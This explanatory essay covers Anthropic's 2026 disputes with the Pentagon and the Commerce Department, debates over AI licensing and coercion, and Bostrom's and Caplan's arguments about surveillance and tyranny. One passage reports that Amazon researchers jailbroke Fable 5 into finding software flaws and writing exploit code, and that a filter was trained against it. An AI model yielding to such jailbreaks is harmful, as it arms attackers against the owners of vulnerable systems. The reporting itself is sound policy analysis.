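Both courts agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety, but they disagreed about why the government had acted. The majority's reasoning, quoted at length in Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), relies on timing. The Pentagon kept giving Anthropic work while it campaigned for safety restrictions throughout 2024 and 2025, and Hegseth acted only when the company refused the contract term.

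Judge Lin also relied on the timing of events. The restrictions had been in place for two years without complaint, and nobody at the Pentagon raised a supply-chain risk until the quarrel reached the press. In his four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, two days after writing it, he emailed Amodei a new draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here." The government later discussed using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, for sensitive work. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of a critic.

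The contract refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon would stop buying from Anthropic, but not why Hegseth told every military supplier to cut all commercial ties with the company or why the housing regulator had to stop using a chatbot. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, and the court's explanation is more plausible for that narrower step.

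The courts also differed on notice. Under the 2018 law, an agency must normally warn a supplier and hear its response before excluding it, unless national security makes the exclusion too urgent to delay, as Hegseth claimed it did. The D.C. Circuit held that any mistake was harmless, because Anthropic received the government's reasons on 19 March and replied, and Hegseth reconsidered his decision in June and upheld it. In the California case, Lin held that the Constitution required a hearing first and that the government had shown no urgency. A company heard only after it is punished must persuade the official who punished it to admit a mistake, while its customers are already leaving.

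The two sides disagreed less about the contract than their public quarrel suggested. Lin wrote that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor it liked, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. She ruled against the government because it had punished the company as well as dropping it. Under questioning, government lawyers retreated from much of Hegseth's announcement and described exceptions that contractors couldn't have known about from his February post. They told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and in some cases to write software for it, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note on the litigation.

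On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because the full court has overturned pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when he wrote on 20 November. For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling.

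### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon, accepting the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI said the agreement nevertheless ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, and that the company would keep control of its technical safeguards. In early March, after criticism, OpenAI announced added wording under which the Pentagon would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance based on data bought from companies.

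The added wording goes beyond a promise to obey the law, since agencies may lawfully buy such data. But the word "intentionally" could still allow incidental collection like that under Section 702. The weapons restriction depends heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy.

Amodei told his staff in a leaked internal memo that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since his company had just lost the business to OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that they might like one military operation and dislike another, but "you don't get to weigh in on that", according to a transcript quoted by Techdirt. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities.

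### Refusal as a check on the state

A government that wants to use AI to watch its citizens needs a supplier. A developer can refuse, much as an informer or a soldier can, and can do so before the system is running. Anthropic's refusal drew public attention to AI surveillance and probably made it harder for OpenAI to sign an agreement without stated limits.

It was also a weak check, for three practical reasons.

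- The Pentagon could go elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. One company's refusal only changes who does the work, unless its product is much better than its rivals'.
- Anthropic couldn't enforce its terms. A developer could train a model to refuse surveillance work, which would be harder to ignore than a clause in a contract. But under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, that sort of training is what makes the supplier a security risk.
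- Refusing was expensive. Anthropic could afford to go to court over billions of dollars in lost revenue. A small company that depended on one federal contract would probably have given in.

The state needed no AI regulator to do any of this. The designations rested on procurement laws from 2010 and 2018, and the other threat on a law from 1950, so Hegseth would have had the same powers even if every frontier-model safety rule had been defeated. The argument that governments gain power over AI companies by regulating AI is therefore incomplete. But the case supports the libertarian suspicion that officials will stretch any power they have. Congress passed the 2018 law to stop spying and sabotage, and Hegseth used it against a company that had openly stated its terms.

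Another drawback of private refusal is that it leaves the limits on state surveillance to whoever runs the leading AI companies. Amodei chose two limits, another executive might choose none, and citizens can't vote on either choice. The Pentagon's principle that lawmakers, not vendors, should decide is an argument for legislation. If Congress banned the surveillance that Anthropic feared, a contract for "all lawful uses" would exclude it, whoever the vendor was.

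### What libertarians and free-market groups asked for

Many free-market groups took Anthropic's side against a Republican administration. The Cato Institute joined a brief with the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) filed its own brief. In *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, a post for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) criticised officials for making flimsy security allegations against businesses and attacking them on social media.

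Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, called Hegseth's order "attempted corporate murder". He accepted that the Pentagon could cancel a contract whose terms it disliked, but not that it could try to ruin the other party. He joined a brief led by the Foundation for American Innovation.

Technology companies had a more direct interest. CCIA, a trade group, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what might get them designated. The industry mostly wants predictable rules for suppliers, which would be worth having even without government surveillance.

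The court briefs sought restraint by trying to get a punishment overturned. Some of the same organisations also want Congress to pass rules for the government. Cato's Jennifer Huddleston drew up her proposals during the dispute, and the Foundation for American Innovation backs the Government Surveillance Reform Act. Neither treated the case as a reason to put new safety duties on developers.

The case also exposed a problem in the 2018 law. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, even though Congress's own words show that it had other threats in mind. If the ruling survives, Congress could limit the law to interference by an adversary, as it did in 2010. That change would protect companies that refuse, without creating a regulator, but the Pentagon could still hire a more willing company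 to do the surveillance.

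## How a frontier AI regulator could become a means of coercion

The Pentagon used procurement laws to punish Anthropic, so it needed no AI regulator. Many libertarians expect that a regulator would make such pressure routine. They object most to an agency that can keep a model off the market, and their argument has four steps:

1. The agency can block a model on safety grounds.
2. Developers come to depend on the agency's goodwill, because a delay costs them money and lets rivals overtake them.
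3. Officials use that dependence to ask for things that have nothing to do with safety, such as changes to what a model tells people, access to users' data or political loyalty.
4. The safety power becomes a power to censor or spy.

Each step relies on the one before it, so the conclusion is less certain than any single step. If a regulator already has the power to block models and each of the three later steps has a 70 percent chance, the chance of ending up with censorship or spying is about 34 percent. Those numbers are invented, but even a one-in-three chance would be a good reason for caution about a power that is hard to take back. When David Sacks made a version of this argument in 2025, it was all prediction, because no American agency claimed the power to block a model until June 2026.

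### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. He had planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but cancelled hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). PBS News reported that Trump disliked the text and didn't want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China. Lobbying had reportedly cut the government's time to examine a new model from 90 days to 30 (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

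The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) deals mainly with models that are good at hacking. Agencies develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its unreleased model qualifies. The developer may then give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

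The disclaimer covers only the section that sets up the testing. Another clause preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers, and a third prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court. An official could therefore use another law to stop a model, as the Commerce Department did ten days after Trump signed the order, and the developer couldn't sue under the disclaimer.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

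Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a special licence to distribute the models "to all destinations worldwide" or to share them with people who weren't US citizens, according to a New York Times report quoted in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, from the free-market newsletter Out of Control. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours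 it cut off both models for everyone.

Lutnick probably relied on export-control law, as the law professor Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Export rules cover information as well as goods, and giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Commerce can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without the public consultation that new regulations normally need. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

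Rozenshtein finds the legal theory plausible but has one large doubt. People who use a model over the internet never receive its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and export rules haven't traditionally covered foreigners' use of software that runs on American servers. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 that would extend the rules to such use.

The government acted because it feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. He said the jailbreak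 enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and called the export control a last resort.

That would be a good reason to act quickly if the facts supported it. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses than all but the most skilled human experts, and if its safeguards had failed, a government would have had only hours to respond. Even a strict libertarian might see intervention then as similar to restraining someone who is lighting a fuse.

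The facts probably didn't support restricting Fable. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same weaknesses, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Commerce did not restrict the other models, and Rozenshtein wrote that it reportedly had no plans to.

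On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the settlement left users with a slightly worse product.

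### Why critics called it licensing

Dean Ball had predicted when Trump signed the order that it would create a licensing system in practice. In *Leviathan Waking*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he told other developers that "you do need an explicit green light from the government now". He repeated the point in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) after OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of companies at the government's request. He wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

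This was literally true for Anthropic, since Lutnick had required a licence. OpenAI is better evidence for Ball's claim about the rest of the industry, because it held back its models without any reported legal order.

Cato's Juan Londoño went further. In mid-July, Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, compared the new arrangement with an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Cato opposes such an agency, and Londoño expects it would suffer from regulatory capture and punish companies the government dislikes. But he called the existing arrangement a "licensing system in disguise" and somehow worse than a formal one. Ball drew the same comparison with the FDA:

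| | The FDA rejects a drug | Commerce restricts Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Congress lists them in a law | Officials published no criteria |
| Reasons | The agency explains them in writing | The letter contained no specifics, and officials gave evidence verbally |
| Challenge | The company can appeal inside the agency, then in court | The company negotiated privately |

The day after the letter arrived, Kevin Frazier (2026) applied some standard tests of the rule of law in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, also for Cato. He complained that the public learned of the decision from Anthropic, not from the government, and that hardly anyone in the industry could have seen it coming. He added that if hacking ability was the reason, other companies should have received letters too.

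Londoño's account is weaker where he concludes that companies which refuse the supposedly voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The government's testing programme didn't exist yet, since agencies had until August to design it. Anthropic had let officials test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and it got into trouble after it refused to withdraw a model already on sale. A developer could reasonably conclude that passing the government's tests offers little protection.

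Secrecy continued after the models returned. In August, reports suggested that the White House wouldn't publish its testing framework. In the Cato Institute's *Cato's Londoño* (2026), Londoño asked how people would then know that the tested models carried no substantial risk of loss of control. He also asked whether a developer that had made a false safety claim could still be liable for damage after the government had approved its model.

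### Dependence on goodwill

Anthropic's standoff with the government in June 2026 is good evidence that AI developers depend on officials' goodwill. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, and it had filed to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that open hostility with the administration could hinder the sale, as could the risk of the government switching off its models again. After the standoff, the company promised to cooperate much more closely with the government.

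The dependence did not make Anthropic fully compliant. The company had refused the request to pull Fable 5, and it kept fighting the Pentagon in court after Commerce lifted the controls.

### Concessions unrelated to safety

Anthropic's public commitments are the best evidence of what Commerce got. The company agreed to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to assign technical staff to work with government testers. It will tell officials about serious jailbreaks and show them its reports on hostile users before publication. It will also set up teams to work on "shared government priorities" and provide substantial computing power for government testing and research.

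Nearly all of this concerns security, and none of it changes what Claude may say about politics or lifts Anthropic's limits on domestic surveillance. The staff and computing power come closest to something demanded in return for approval, since the company is giving them to the people who decide whether it may sell its product. Lutnick also wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a phrase broad enough to cover almost any demand. The Fable case doesn't show officials trading approval for something unrelated to safety, but the talks were private, so that can't be ruled out.

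Two other cases are better evidence for that step, although officials in both used the government's power as a customer, not as a regulator, to get the terms they wanted. Hegseth used procurement law to demand that Anthropic give up its limits on surveillance and weapons. According to Chatham House, a national security directive of 5 June required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their products.

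The closest parallel is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), which involved insurance regulation. A New York state regulator wrote to insurance companies about their dealings with the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, and the group sued, arguing that she had used her power over insurers to punish its political speech. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the claim to go ahead. In Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, the legal scholar Genevieve Lakier explained that the key question is whether officials threaten to use their powers in order to make companies silence speech that the government couldn't ban itself. The case is evidence that a regulator with a legitimate job can be tempted to use it against political opponents, and that courts will sometimes intervene, though the ruling came six years after the regulator's 2018 letters.

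### Penalties for speech

Many libertarians fear control over speech most, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Congresswoman Harriet Hageman's *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI* quotes a House subcommittee report that treats earlier government inspections of unreleased models as part of a censorship regime under President Biden. Those inspections were voluntary, and the inspectors couldn't stop a release. The report's complaint about pressure on companies to "advance equity" is more relevant, because it concerns what models tell people.

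Sacks worried about discrimination laws for the same reason, and the Cato Institute's *Cato Expert* (2026) makes a similar complaint about a Colorado law that Elon Musk's xAI is challenging in court. Governments can enforce such laws without a frontier regulator, but an agency that could delay a release could more easily ask for the same changes, and its officials wouldn't have to put the request in writing.

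Constitutional law offers some protection. The think tank TechFreedom argues that the First Amendment protects AI outputs, so most rules based on the content of those outputs would fail strict scrutiny, the hardest test courts apply to a law. It tells both parties to imagine their opponents deciding what AI may say. If judges agree that the outputs are protected, an official who openly refused to approve a model because of its political answers would probably lose in court. But this protection would not help if a company quietly changed the answers to avoid a delay, because the company would never sue.

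Officials can also punish companies for their own speech. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Thomas Berry of the Cato Institute argued that officials had retaliated against protected speech by punishing the company for refusing to change its algorithm and guidelines. The two courts that ruled on the dispute disagreed on whether this was retaliation against protected speech. EFF's *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* adds that the penalties signaled to other companies that they should follow the government's wishes, which could affect firms that officials never threaten.

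On 20 October, less than a month after the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon, Cato published *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026). Londoño observes that policymakers have moved quickly to restrain frontier developers, while the government's power to sanction those developers has few clear limits. He argues that without clear rules, that power endangers constitutionally protected expression, and that restraining the government is as urgent as restraining developers.

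The word "equally" matters because someone can accept Londoño's complaint and still want rules for developers. His argument is about a power that officials already have and would keep even if Congress never passed another AI safety law.

### Nationalisation

Some people fear that the government will end up owning the leading AI systems, either by taking over a company or by building a central system itself. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act was a small step in that direction, since he wanted to force Anthropic to supply Claude on his terms. For two weeks in June, Commerce also decided who could use Mythos 5, which is one of an owner's most important powers. An annex to the letter of 26 June listed the approved organisations.

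Still, the government had no ownership stake, and Lutnick gave up most of that control within three weeks. Officials who can decide who a company's customers are may also see less reason to buy the company, since they get much of the control without paying for it. The events of June are only weak evidence for the prediction of nationalisation.

State ownership would be a bad outcome by libertarian standards. It would give officials direct control of the AI assistant that Sacks feared, and no private owner would be left to refuse to help with surveillance, as Anthropic did. The competition he found reassuring would also disappear if the government merged the companies.

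According to TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026), a summary of his remarks, Ball also opposes state ownership because he thinks it would damage international trust and could eventually lead to tyranny. He would have regulators supervise AI companies roughly as they supervise banks, looking at the whole company instead of approving each product. In an emergency, he would have the government use the Defense Production Act to get priority access to computing power. This is milder than seizure but still compulsion, so a strict libertarian would want a narrow definition of "emergency".

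### No regulator, or a regulator bound by law

Opponents of regulation can fairly cite June 2026 as proof that officials who can block a model will use the power badly. But Lutnick's power came from export-control law, not a safety statute, and Hegseth had used procurement law. Neither man had to apply fixed criteria for when an AI model is too dangerous. The lack of a frontier regulator didn't protect Anthropic, and it left the company with no published standard it could show it had met.

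A country without a frontier regulator would therefore need new laws too. Congress would have to narrow the existing powers, for instance by specifying that remote use of a model isn't an export. In January, the House voted to expand them instead.

Narrowing those powers would also be risky. Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. If that happened and no official could act, the public would have to rely on the developer to withdraw a lucrative product. Anthropic declined to withdraw its product over a jailbreak in June. That decision was probably right, but another company might misjudge a more serious jailbreak.

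Many of the critics wanted a law that binds officials. Londoño asked Congress for a "statutorily bound regime" limited to significant risks, with checks on the regulators. Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball also called for legislation, as did Out of Control. But the critics don't all want the same law. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a fair process, and Americans for Responsible Innovation wants it to have that power in extraordinary situations. Londoño considers heavy-handed pre-approval a deeply flawed way to govern AI. Out of Control suggests that Anthropic will use the episode to promote the licensing it already favoured, which would also burden smaller rivals.

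What happened in June would probably have been different if a statute had required officials to publish their reasons, apply the same test to every developer and defend the order before a judge within days. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks partly by how much they help an attacker beyond what other tools already offer. On that measure, Lutnick would have struggled to justify restricting Fable 5 while leaving GPT-5.5 on sale.

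Such a statute would have to be the only law under which officials could restrict a model for safety reasons. Otherwise they would use whichever law had the fewest requirements, and the safety regulator would give them one more way to apply pressure. The June order shows how easily that can happen, since it promised not to create licensing but left every other power in place.

Procedures can fail even when a law requires them. Hegseth claimed urgency to skip the usual notice to Anthropic, and the D.C. Circuit called any mistake harmless. A safety statute would need an emergency power, and officials would be tempted to use it when there was no emergency. It would help if each emergency order expired after a couple of weeks unless a judge extended it. Londoño complains that the FDA has imposed extra reviews for political reasons. If that is right, even an established agency with published rules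 can bend them.

Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees room for a light-touch federal law because anything Congress passes in 2027 must survive a presidential veto. That veto protects companies from heavy rules, but it also makes it harder to limit officials' discretion, because the president can reject a law that would take discretion away from his own officials.

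The June episode is strong evidence against giving officials discretion over releases without fixed criteria or effective appeal. It is much weaker evidence against frontier-model safety rules in general, because disclosure and incident-reporting rules give officials no say over releases. Anyone who proposes pre-release approval has to explain why its procedures would hold up better than those in the procurement law.

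## Whether preventing catastrophe would require mass surveillance

A well-written statute can limit how officials use a power to block AI models, but it can't help much if preventing a catastrophe requires the state to watch everybody, because the safety measure would then be the very surveillance that libertarians fear. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that some future technology might make such surveillance necessary. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that a lasting tyranny would itself be a catastrophe, and that uniting the world against other dangers could bring it about.

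### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one only by luck.

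Bostrom's main example is an imagined world where physics is different and anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. In the imagined world, governments could try to suppress the discovery, but other physicists would soon repeat it. Threats of punishment would also fail, because a few people would destroy a city even if they knew the police would catch them. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this, which would mean over 8,000 such people in a world of eight billion.

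The hypothesis itself is conditional. If technological development continues, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". By that condition Bostrom means today's world, which has three relevant features:

- States can't watch and intercept people well enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible.
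- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have varied motives, and a few would accept ruin for themselves in order to destroy others.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He chose a threshold short of extinction because he thought even people who distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent harm on that scale.

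Bostrom doubts that anyone could change human motives enough to make a difference, so he concentrates on extremely effective policing, which would stop small groups, and effective global governance, which would stop states. Which one is necessary depends on the danger. If a new weapon gave a huge advantage to whichever country struck first, watching citizens would hardly help, and he suspects it could make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states with strong control over their people. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, the world would need both, because a single country that refused to police its laboratories would endanger everyone.

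To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that hangs around the neck. AI classifies what each wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. Bostrom says the tag's Orwellian name is deliberate. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. As AI makes surveillance cheaper, the price becomes less of an obstacle.

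### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom calls it an open question whether the world is vulnerable, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it isn't. He says that his argument supplies a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, but he doesn't recommend the panopticon. The strength of that reason depends on how probable it is that the world is vulnerable.

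He also lists what could go wrong. Despots could use the system to protect themselves from rebellion, intolerant majorities could enforce their views, and people who knew everything was recorded might stop saying anything unusual. A world government captured by a bad ideology could make political progress impossible. He suggests starting with narrow measures, such as tracking dangerous laboratory materials and checking the backgrounds of people who work with them.

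Bostrom's argument should still alarm libertarians, partly because of timing. A surveillance system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give the world only days or hours to react, so a government might have to build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. He quotes a warning by Julian Sanchez, published by the Cato Institute in 2013, that such a system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful if the wrong people got hold of it. Bostrom accepts that this "turnkey totalitarianism" is a risk, but says it might be worth taking.

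The other part concerns legitimacy. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis goes, one superpower able to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency would be enough. He isn't endorsing this, but it means a government could satisfy his conditions without anyone's consent.

### Caplan's totalitarian threat

Caplan set out the opposing danger in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones didn't last long. Caplan asks whether they were bound to fail or the world was lucky.

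He thinks luck had a lot to do with it. Nazi Germany fell only because it lost a war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their regimes were very secure even while millions starved. The Soviet Union and China changed when power passed to Nikita Khrushchev, Deng Xiaoping and Mikhail Gorbachev, who were less willing than their predecessors to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Party officials had also seen that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and many lost faith in their own system.

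A regime could protect its future leaders from this doubt by cutting off contact with the outside world. But then it couldn't borrow foreign ideas, its economy and army would fall behind, and its neighbours could eventually overwhelm it. A totalitarian world government would have no rival states, so its officials would have nothing to compare it with, and it could stagnate for centuries without being overtaken.

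Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He put the chance at 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries didn't fall, and at 25 percent if it fell to one. He admitted that these were guesses, but thought that stating them made the argument clearer than calling every risk "serious".

Caplan thought that better surveillance would help a regime find dissidents but probably wouldn't help it last longer, since a government can keep a country afraid by jailing a few thousand people a year. He saw the main threat to such a regime as a secret doubter who rises to the top of the party, and he expected that only something like brain scans or genetic screening could expose that person. Language models weaken this part of his argument. A regime that had a model read everything its officials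 had written over twenty years would have a fair chance of finding the next Gorbachev. It could also replace many officials with AI agents that have no private doubts.

Caplan and Bostrom disagree more about the facts than about principle. Caplan concedes that a slight risk of totalitarianism would be "the lesser evil" if drastic measures were the only way to survive. He thinks people seldom face that choice, because most problems that once seemed intolerable turned out to be bearable, and drastic cures were often worse than the problems. In a 2008 post on Econlib, he wrote that of all the dangers covered in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, only nuclear war gave him pause, and that he had never lost a night's sleep over totalitarianism, the subject of his own chapter.

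Bostrom and Caplan also disagree about whether one country could use a breakthrough to dominate the world. Bostrom had suggested that AI or nanotechnology might allow this. Caplan answered that modern communications would let rivals catch up before the leader could take over. If he is right, competition between countries protects people from tyranny as well as from stagnation. That competition also makes it harder for any one country to slow down a dangerous technology.

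### Replies to Bostrom

In *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism*, the writer Max Borders objects more to the remedy than to the hypothesis. He accepts that a disturbed biologist working in a garage could create a deadly microbe, but he points out that states hold all the records for mass killing and asks who will regulate the regulators. He would rather reduce the number of people willing to use violence, although he admits that this can't eliminate the risk.

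The record of states is a good reason to fear them, but it is little evidence of how dangerous individuals working in a garage could become. Individuals have so far killed fewer people than states partly because they lacked the means, and the hypothesis concerns a world in which they have them. Borders also relies on the disputed theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan whose research American officials had helped to fund. If the theory were right, it would show that officials can supervise research badly, but it would also be a reason to supervise laboratories better, which doesn't require watching the public.

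Others doubt that the danger is as likely as Bostrom suggests. The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance, according to a summary of Hanson (2018), *Vulnerable world hypothesis*. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is surely true, but Bostrom's argument requires only one such person in a million. The objection would have to show that such people are rarer than that or too disorganised to use whatever they find.

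*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the same forum, gives the most developed reply. It argues that new technologies can also be antidotes. Better vaccines and protective equipment, for example, would reduce the danger from engineered diseases without anyone spying on laboratories. If every black ball has an antidote, drawing many balls at once is safer because a black ball and its antidote may arrive together.

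That effect is small unless people draw a large share of the urn at once. Suppose the urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and its only antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes before the antidote half the time. If they draw ten at a time, the two arrive together one time in eleven, and the black ball comes first about 45 percent of the time. Faster progress helps more if the world can survive for a while without the antidote, because it shortens the wait. It doesn't help if the first use of the technology is fatal.

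The essayist is more persuasive about the surveillance state itself. To keep control, it would have to crush dissent, which governments have often done through mass killing. It would want to monopolise powerful weapons, so it would search for black balls. It would also connect an AI system to cameras on every person and let that system summon armed police. Anyone worried about losing control of AI should regard this as one of the worst systems to lose control of.

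One reader objected that the essay misstates Bostrom's position, since Bostrom himself discusses the dangers of surveillance and never calls his plan a complete solution. The objection is fair, but it does not undermine the essayist's main point. Bostrom mostly asks what a government with these powers could do, while the essayist uses public choice theory to ask what its officials would have reason to do. The essayist does allow that modest international oversight of nuclear weapons, AI and bioweapons might reduce risk without the dangers of a global state.

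### Comparing the two risks

The disagreement depends on how much a safety regime would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. Suppose a regime cuts the probability of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points but adds 1 point to the probability of tyranny, and tyranny would be half as bad as the catastrophe. If the catastrophe counts as a loss of 1, the regime gains 0.02 and loses 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005, so it is worth having. If it adds 5 points to the probability of tyranny, it loses 0.025 and does more harm than good. The break-even point is 4 points.

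The table shows the net result when the regime cuts the risk of catastrophe by 2 points.

| Added risk of permanent tyranny | Tyranny half as bad | Equally bad | Twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | +0.015 | +0.010 | 0 |
| 2 points | +0.010 | 0 | −0.020 |
| 5 points | −0.005 | −0.030 | −0.080 |

All these numbers are invented. Nobody knows how much a given regime would reduce the risk of catastrophe or add to the risk of tyranny. How bad tyranny would be is partly a moral judgment, which more evidence can't settle. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, which would put him to the right of the middle column.

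His probabilities are more useful, even as guesses. Replacing today's many countries with a single world government would add 24.9 percentage points to the risk of lasting world tyranny. If that tyranny were half as bad as a catastrophe, the world government would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 12.5 points over the same period to break even. A safety rule that left the number of countries unchanged would start from a total risk of tyranny of 0.1%, on his figures. His estimates are therefore a strong objection to world government but a weak one to rules within a single country. However, they leave out a dictatorship confined to one large country, which would still be very bad for the people living there.

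The calculation also leaves out factors that could change the answer. People would bear the everyday harms of surveillance, such as self-censorship and abuse by individual officers, even if no tyrant ever took power. The two risks also affect each other. Caplan notes that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, so their governments overlook disasters, as Stalin did when he ignored evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Bostrom, however, suggests that a careful system built in calm times might lower the risk of tyranny by preventing a cruder one that frightened governments would build after the first attack. The added risk in the first column could then be negative.

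### How many people AI proposals would watch

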